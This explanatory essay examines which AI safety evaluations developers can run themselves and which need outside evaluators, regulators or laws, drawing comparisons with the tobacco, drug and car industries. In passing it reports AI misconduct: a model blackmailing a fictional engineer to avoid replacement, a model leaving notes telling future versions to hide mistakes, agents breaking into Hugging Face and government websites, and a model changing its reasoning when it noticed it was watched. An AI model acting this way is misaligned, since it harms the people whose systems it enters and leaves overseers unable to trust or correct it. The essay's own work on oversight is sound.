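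Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI assessing whether training encourages models to evade control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether the models' written reasoning would reveal it. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to say publicly what it could not examine. When Apollo cannot independently confirm something an employee tells it, it can publish the information only if OpenAI formally attests to it.

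In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's choice of Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. In December, Apollo said that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave it unable to reach a conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). An evaluator that sees only a small part of a model's activity can easily miss rare misbehavior, much as drug trials miss rare side effects.

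Evaluators differ in their financial and business ties to developers. METR takes no payment, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs the developers' permission to do its work. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its evaluations, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

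### Grants to outside researchers

Researchers at universities and nonprofits get most of their money for AI safety from foundations, governments and AI developers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded largely by a Facebook co-founder and now called Coefficient Giving, offered $40 million for technical research in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project that year with about £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under control. The project's partners included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, and OpenAI later added money.

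Developers also give grants directly. In 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. That year, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists started a fund of more than $10 million. These sums are small for the companies. By comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year.

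A developer can direct the research it funds without interfering in it, by supporting people whose methods and interests it already likes, as companies did with heart drug researchers in the 1970s. When a government institute awards the grants, the institute chooses whom to fund, even if companies contribute. Independent researchers may still need a developer to give them access to unreleased models.

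### Which outside checks are law

The developers' pledges are not legally binding, and neither is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on September 29, 2026, and promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

AI companies have a mixed record of keeping earlier promises. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* summarizes a study that scored 16 companies on commitments they had made to the White House since 2023. They averaged 53% overall. On helping outsiders find and report flaws, they averaged 34.4%, with OpenAI scoring 100% and eight companies scoring zero. The researchers could score only what the companies had made public, so some may have done more.

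California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety plan that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require them to hire any. Illinois has gone further with a law that requires independent audits. New York's law on frontier models takes effect on January 1, 2027.

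European Union law has required developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2, 2025. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and seek access to source code. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code that accompanies the law commits its signatories to use independent outside evaluators in many cases.

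Federal officials and companies have tried to override the American state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which federal rules would displace conflicting state AI laws. Critics argue that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

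The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July, would stop states from imposing new risk disclosure, third-party audit and incident reporting requirements on AI developers. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes a Utah legislator who objected to a three-year limit on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

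Anthropic privately circulated a rival draft bill, which leaked in October. It would require outside evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report certain imminent dangers to it within 72 hours. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. A developer could still replace a strict evaluator for its next evaluation, unless the law or a regulator prevented it.

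The draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast that often covers AI risk, says the laws it would mostly undo include those of California, Illinois and New York. He thinks Anthropic should have left more power with the states because it had reason to distrust federal officials, some of whom were hostile to it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic agreed to revise it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

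On November 30 Amodei proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed third parties, with a federal minimum that states could exceed (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December, so the state laws still stood.

### What developers have published against themselves

Developers do publish findings that embarrass them. Anthropic reported in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer who was about to replace it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide mistakes from users. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models in 2025. VentureBeat reports that in these tests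 OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than a Claude model, meaning that it behaved more as its developers intended.

These disclosures show that the companies publish at least some bad results, but not how many they hide, because no one outside the companies has a full list of their tests like the FDA's list of antidepressant trials. A developer may also benefit from publishing bad results if readers then see it as careful.

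The breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, is a useful test of what outsiders add. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, 2026, four days before OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

OpenAI investigated the incident, and the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined it separately. All three published reports on August 26. METR estimated that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers. The public therefore had an outside account of the scale and apparent aim, but METR depended on OpenAI for the agents' records and began only after the harm was done. In a different case, Transluce revealed in September that OpenAI agents had broken into American and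 Australian government websites, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI chose Transluce as one of its evaluators two months later.

### Allegations of suppressed and steered research

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which technology companies allegedly interfered with research, but it cannot show how common such cases are because it argues from examples. Four current or former Meta employees alleged that the company had deleted evidence about risks to children using its virtual reality products, and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, said that Google fired her in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models. Google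 described her departure as a resignation.

The article also criticizes Meta's researchers for applying a looser standard to benefits than to bad news. One study of well-being counted a benefit as statistically significant if a result at least that large would arise by chance less than 10% of the time. A study of the 2020 election found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Trump by 2.6%, with a 1.5% probability of a result that extreme by chance. The researchers had measured many outcomes, so they applied a correction, which is good practice. It raised the probability to 7.6%, and they did not treat the effect as significant.

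OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the fall of 2026. Wiblin calls the reasons OpenAI gave them weak and probably pretextual. OpenAI later cited a larger breach of trust without explaining it, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that a leak investigation led to the firings. These accounts do not establish that OpenAI was suppressing the researchers' work, but the firings may make other safety staff more cautious.

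OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath is better documented. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, announced this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. It did not disclose that OpenAI had paid for them until December 20, the day OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier and admitted that it should have insisted on more openness.

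OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 the following April, it solved about 10%. Epoch used a newer set of problems, and the public version had less computing power than the one OpenAI had tested, so the lower score does not prove that OpenAI cheated. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but the same arrangement in a safety test would raise the same doubts.

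### Counting the ties between companies and researchers

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, measured how often researchers have links to the companies they study. They collected 295 papers on social media, by 1,210 authors, from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They used public records to find authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them or collaborated with their staff. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's required disclosure period of three to five years.

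About 49% of the papers had at least one author with such a tie, but a reader could identify a tie from only 20% of them. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had an author with a tie. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. About a third of the academic editors also had ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers whose names were public. None of the papers disclosed the editors' or reviewers' ties. The researchers estimated that about 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers.

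That estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who gave their names. The definition of a tie is also broad, since writing a paper with a Microsoft employee counts even if the later paper is about Facebook. But the count probably misses many grants. The researchers checked editors' résumés and found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors.

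The study found that papers with ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation and rarer in research on how platforms behave. This fits the idea that companies direct attention toward their users, but it could also occur because researchers who study misinformation need more data from the companies. Unlike Barnes and Bero's work on passive smoking, the study did not test whether papers with ties reached more favorable conclusions.

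A study by Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and colleagues (2026) examines AI companies more directly, though it covers lawmaking rather than research. The team read 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 instances of 27 patterns of corporate influence, including lobbying, retaliation against critics and hiring former officials. The most common patterns included disputed interpretations of existing laws and efforts to control the public debate, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers drew parallels with tobacco, drug and oil companies. Because the study relied on news coverage, its counts reflect what journalists reported, not how often companies used each tactic or whether it worked.

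## Which AI safety work the precedents would leave to developers

Birhane's team compared AI companies as a whole with tobacco, drug and oil companies. The comparison is more useful when applied to one kind of safety work at a time, because a company can be reliable about one danger and unreliable about another. Merck ran the trial that showed Vioxx caused heart attacks, but it also hired writers to produce favorable articles about the drug. Four questions drawn from these cases help decide which safety work developers can keep.

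*Does the developer gain from a true answer?* A carmaker that finds a weak latch in a prototype can fix it for a few dollars, so it wants its engineers to find it. Once it has sold 100,000 cars with that latch, it may be better off if nobody discovers the flaw. An AI developer that is still training a model is like the carmaker with a prototype, and gains from finding flaws.

*Can an outsider repeat the test or see the raw data?* Anyone can buy a car and crash-test it, so a carmaker takes a risk if it makes a false claim about crash safety. Outsiders could recount the suicidal events in Study 329 only after they obtained the original case report forms.

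*Would a bad result threaten the main product?* General Motors could have replaced the Cobalt's weak switch and kept selling the car, but Philip Morris could not have taken the nicotine out of its cigarettes without losing many of its customers.

*Does anyone enforce follow-through?* The makers of Tavneos kept selling the drug for years while its required safety study enrolled few patients.

Developers can keep work when they want the true answer and a bad result would do them little damage. When a bad result would threaten the product, someone else should choose the question, judge the answer and publish it. If outsiders can't repeat a test, they need to watch the developer more closely. The public shouldn't rely on a developer's promise to finish a study if nobody enforces it.

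### Six kinds of work

| Work | Closest precedent | Developer gains from a true answer? | Outsiders can check? | Bad result threatens the product? | Who enforces follow-through? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making its own models behave | Car engineering | Yes | The finished model, but not the training | Rarely | Customers, partly | Leave to developers |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities before release | Drug trials | Partly | Only with special access | Sometimes | EU law; elsewhere mostly company policy | Developers pay and help run the tests; outsiders set the pass mark and judge |
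| Comparing developers' models | Crash ratings | Only if it does well | Yes, for models on sale | Sometimes | Buyers, if they see the ratings | Leave to outsiders |
| Monitoring and incident reports after release | Postmarketing studies and defect reports | Less than before release | Rarely, because developers hold the logs | Sometimes | Some laws | Developers collect; the law decides what they must report |
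| Research on harms that could limit sales | Tobacco | Often not | Only with developers' data | Yes | Courts, usually late | Leave to outsiders, with a legal right to data |
| Judging whether the evidence is good enough | Drug regulator | Only if the answer is yes | Only with the raw evidence | Yes | Rarely anyone | Give to a regulator |

Developers have a strong commercial reason to make their models behave, since few businesses will pay for an AI agent that ignores instructions. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that in OpenAI's internal test of models that operate a computer, the share of outcomes in which the model misbehaved fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with GPT-6 Astra. Developers also criticize their own methods. According to Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic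 published a paper in November 2026 arguing that tests with a single prompt may miss how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model sometimes recognized that researchers were watching and changed its explanations. A developer that trains a model to do well on its own tests could end up with a model that does well only on those tests, much as carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that IIHS crashed. Outsiders should therefore evaluate the finished model with tests the developer has not seen.

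Developers can't be trusted to compare their own models fairly with rivals', just as each manufacturer's antipsychotic tended to win its own trials. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites reports that Meta may have submitted a specially tuned model to a public ranking and released a different one. A rating body could avoid this by testing the version that ordinary customers use.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tried something similar in the spring of 2026, when its investigators posed as users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours of testing, each chatbot had supplied information that could help someone plan an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks*. Readers can't rank the four, because the GAO did not reveal which chatbot gave which answers and tried only one of its two scenarios on each. Naming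 the weakest chatbot might have sent attackers to it, a risk that crash raters don't face. A rating body could give the company time to fix the fault before naming the chatbot.

Developers have to do most of the monitoring after release because they hold the records of what users and models did. The law should therefore require them to report specific events, as NHTSA does for crashes of automated cars, and to keep their records. After GAO auditors had suspicious conversations with chatbots, two companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether this was a safety measure or an error. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) proposes continuous monitoring modeled on drug safety and cites a finding that only 9% of AI-based medical tools registered with the FDA have a plan for surveillance after release.

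The hardest research to leave with developers is on possible harms that could limit sales, such as teenagers becoming dependent on chatbots. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how Meta handled similar questions about social media. Meta's own researchers found that "eating disorder adjacent" posts made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. But in a later collaboration, Meta barred four outside laboratories from asking what posts teenagers had seen.

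Data that a company chooses to share can also be wrong. Researchers in an earlier Meta program waited almost two years for a dataset. After publishing several papers, they learned that it left out nearly half of the users whose politics Meta had identified. Meta also used 63 temporary measures against harmful content during a study of the 2020 election, and the researchers did not report them when they published. Outsiders therefore need a right to check the data and to know what the company changed during a study. A levy on developers could pay for this work, as California's cigarette tax pays for research on smoking.

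A dispute over Anthropic's risk reporting shows why developers should not judge their own evidence. In August 2026 the company publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic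 acceleration".

Anthropic had written the threshold and measured itself against it, and no American regulator had the job of settling its disagreement with METR. The company was also preparing to sell shares publicly, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so it had reasons to look both fast and safe. The disagreement was small and rested on uncertain estimates, but drug regulators also have to settle close cases.

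### One capability test, run two ways

Suppose a developer has a new model that may be able to break into company networks. The developer's policy requires extra safeguards if the model completes at least half of 40 practice break-ins. The model always succeeds at 10 of them, succeeds in half of its attempts at another 12, and never succeeds at the remaining 18.

If the staff give the model one attempt at each task, it will complete about 16 of the 40, and the developer can release it without the safeguards. If they allow five attempts and count any success, the chance of completing each of the 12 uncertain tasks rises from 50% to 97% (1 − 0.5⁵), and the model will complete about 22 tasks, more than half.

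Both rules are defensible, because a real attacker can try again but a failed attempt may alert the victim. Whoever chooses the number of attempts therefore largely determines the result, as the sponsors of antipsychotic trials did when they chose the doses.

| Job | Developer control | Split design |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | The developer sets the tasks, attempts and pass mark, and can change them after a trial run | An evaluator sets them before anyone runs the test; the developer can object in writing |
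| Paying | The developer | All large developers pay into a fund, which hires the evaluator |
| Running the study | The developer's staff | The developer's staff; the evaluator reruns some tasks |
| Holding the data | The developer | The developer, with a full copy for the evaluator |
| Judging the result | The developer | The evaluator decides whether the model passed; a regulator decides what follows |
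| Publishing | The developer, in a system card | The evaluator publishes the score and the rules, but not the attack methods |

In the split design, the developer's staff run much of the evaluation because they know best how to get good results from the model. But they may not try very hard, since a high score costs the company money, so the evaluator also runs some tasks with its own methods.

The evaluator can catch grading errors without reading all 200 records that five attempts at 40 tasks would produce. If the developer had wrongly marked five completed tasks as failures, the score would fall from 22 to 17 and the safeguards would not apply to the model. An evaluator who checked 10 tasks at random would have a 78% chance of picking at least one of the five.

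The evaluator would also need a baseline. Anthropic questioned whether the GAO's tests showed that chatbots offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. The GAO agreed that a controlled comparison would be useful but thought that measuring the advantage was outside its remit. In the invented test, the baseline could be human hackers attempting the same 40 tasks without the model.

METR's autumn work at Anthropic had some features of the split design. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

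METR judged the evidence and published its conclusions, but Anthropic controlled how much of the evidence readers saw. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. A regulator could read the full version in confidence, as the FDA reads patient records, so the public would not have to rely on METR alone.

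The split design could delay a release while competitors go ahead, unless the rules apply to them too. A fixed plan could also miss a danger nobody expected, so developers should be free to run extra tests and report them separately.

### Warnings that tobacco companies never gave

Cigarette companies denied for decades that smoking caused cancer, while the heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology could cause a catastrophe. Critics have suggested that the executives say this to promote their products, distract from present harms or win rules that keep out competitors. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that all these explanations are false.

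Alexander points out that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Some employees gave up valuable shares when they left to warn the public. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

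This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the danger and that at least some of their leaders sincerely believe in it, but it doesn't show that the companies disclose everything they know. Amodei warned in September that AI was speeding up AI research, yet METR concluded that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration. But METR could publish its conclusion within months, whereas Victor DeNoble's lever-pressing study took more than 20 years to appear.

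Critics also have a reasonable point about present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, notes that experts for Meta and YouTube told a court that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. He thinks AI executives talk about extinction to draw attention away from problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. He infers this partly from timing, because the warnings spread in 2023 while the European Union was negotiating its AI law. But AI was improving quickly that year, so sincere worry would explain the timing equally well.

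Sincere beliefs and commercial interests can support the same policy. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that many of the industry's views on safety were "very genuinely held", but warned against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". American developers compete with cheaper Chinese models that customers can download and run themselves. Strict rules could protect the public from those models and protect the American companies' sales.

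In *We've been here before!*, the psychologist and AI critic Olivia Guest (2026) makes the stronger accusation that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public, as tobacco companies did. Proving this about tobacco companies took millions of internal documents, and no comparable archive exists for AI developers.

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla made a more cautious comparison in 2021, arguing that company money distorts research whether or not anyone intends it. They reported that 58% of the AI ethics faculty they examined had received funding from large technology companies. In the article *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar*, they acknowledge that the analogy with tobacco is imperfect and consider company money more acceptable for technical problems than for ethics. Their position supports leaving developers the work of getting models to function as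 intended and moving research on harm elsewhere.

The tobacco comparison therefore holds best for harms from products already on sale, because companies can lose money in court over those harms. Florida has sued OpenAI, and the chatbot company Character.AI has settled claims, according to *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026). According to Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, eight state attorneys general have accused OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. No court has tested those claims, but a developer that expects such lawsuits has the same reason as Reynolds to avoid studying the harm or to keep the results with its lawyers.

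### Fast models and scarce evaluators

A drug stays the same during a ten-year trial, but developers replace their models within months. When the GAO published its results in November 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the GAO had tested an older version of ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. A regulator that took ten months to review each model, as the FDA does with a standard drug application, would often finish after the developer had released the next one.

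OpenAI's response to the GAO also shows how outsiders could keep up with AI development. The company took 325 of the reviewed responses and gave the requests that had prompted them to GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and gave safer answers. Drug companies can't repeat a trial this way, because they would need new patients. An evaluator who kept the requests could run them on every new version without waiting for the developer. The tests would still need updating, since a developer could train a model to refuse those particular requests. The speed of AI development is therefore a reason to give outsiders permanent access and automate the tests, but not to let developers judge the results.

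Outsiders also lack staff and information. The specialists interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the neutrality of company research, but acknowledged that companies have skilled researchers and data from many users. Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

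Each outsider with deep access is also a possible source of leaks. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. These risks are reasons to have a few well-funded evaluators with good security and to let developers' staff run much of the testing.

Evaluators have their own interests even when developers don't pay them. An evaluator whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may lean toward alarming conclusions, much as the flight attendants' institute might have leaned toward finding harm from smoke. Williams and Scurrell, who belonged to OpenAI's network of outside testers, suggest requiring companies to change evaluators regularly and protecting whistleblowers. They also warn that audits can become rituals that produce documents without improving safety.

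A fund shared by all developers would prevent any one developer from dismissing a strict evaluator, but developers as a group might still prefer lenient ones. The Health Effects Institute is a better model because its funders have opposed interests.

### The sample of famous scandals

Vioxx, the Cobalt and Study 329 became famous because someone exposed a company's bad conduct. Honest company studies rarely attract journalists, so the famous cases make industry research look worse than it usually is. Faults that companies managed to hide have the opposite effect, because nobody can write about them.

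Studies that count every trial in a defined group largely avoid this problem, and they show less bias than the scandals suggest. For example, Erick Turner's team found that companies had accurately reported most trials of the newer antidepressants it examined. These results justify outside judging and compulsory publication, but not a ban on company research, which would also have prevented the accurate reports.

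Researchers could make a similar count for AI if developers had to register each dangerous-capability test before running it.
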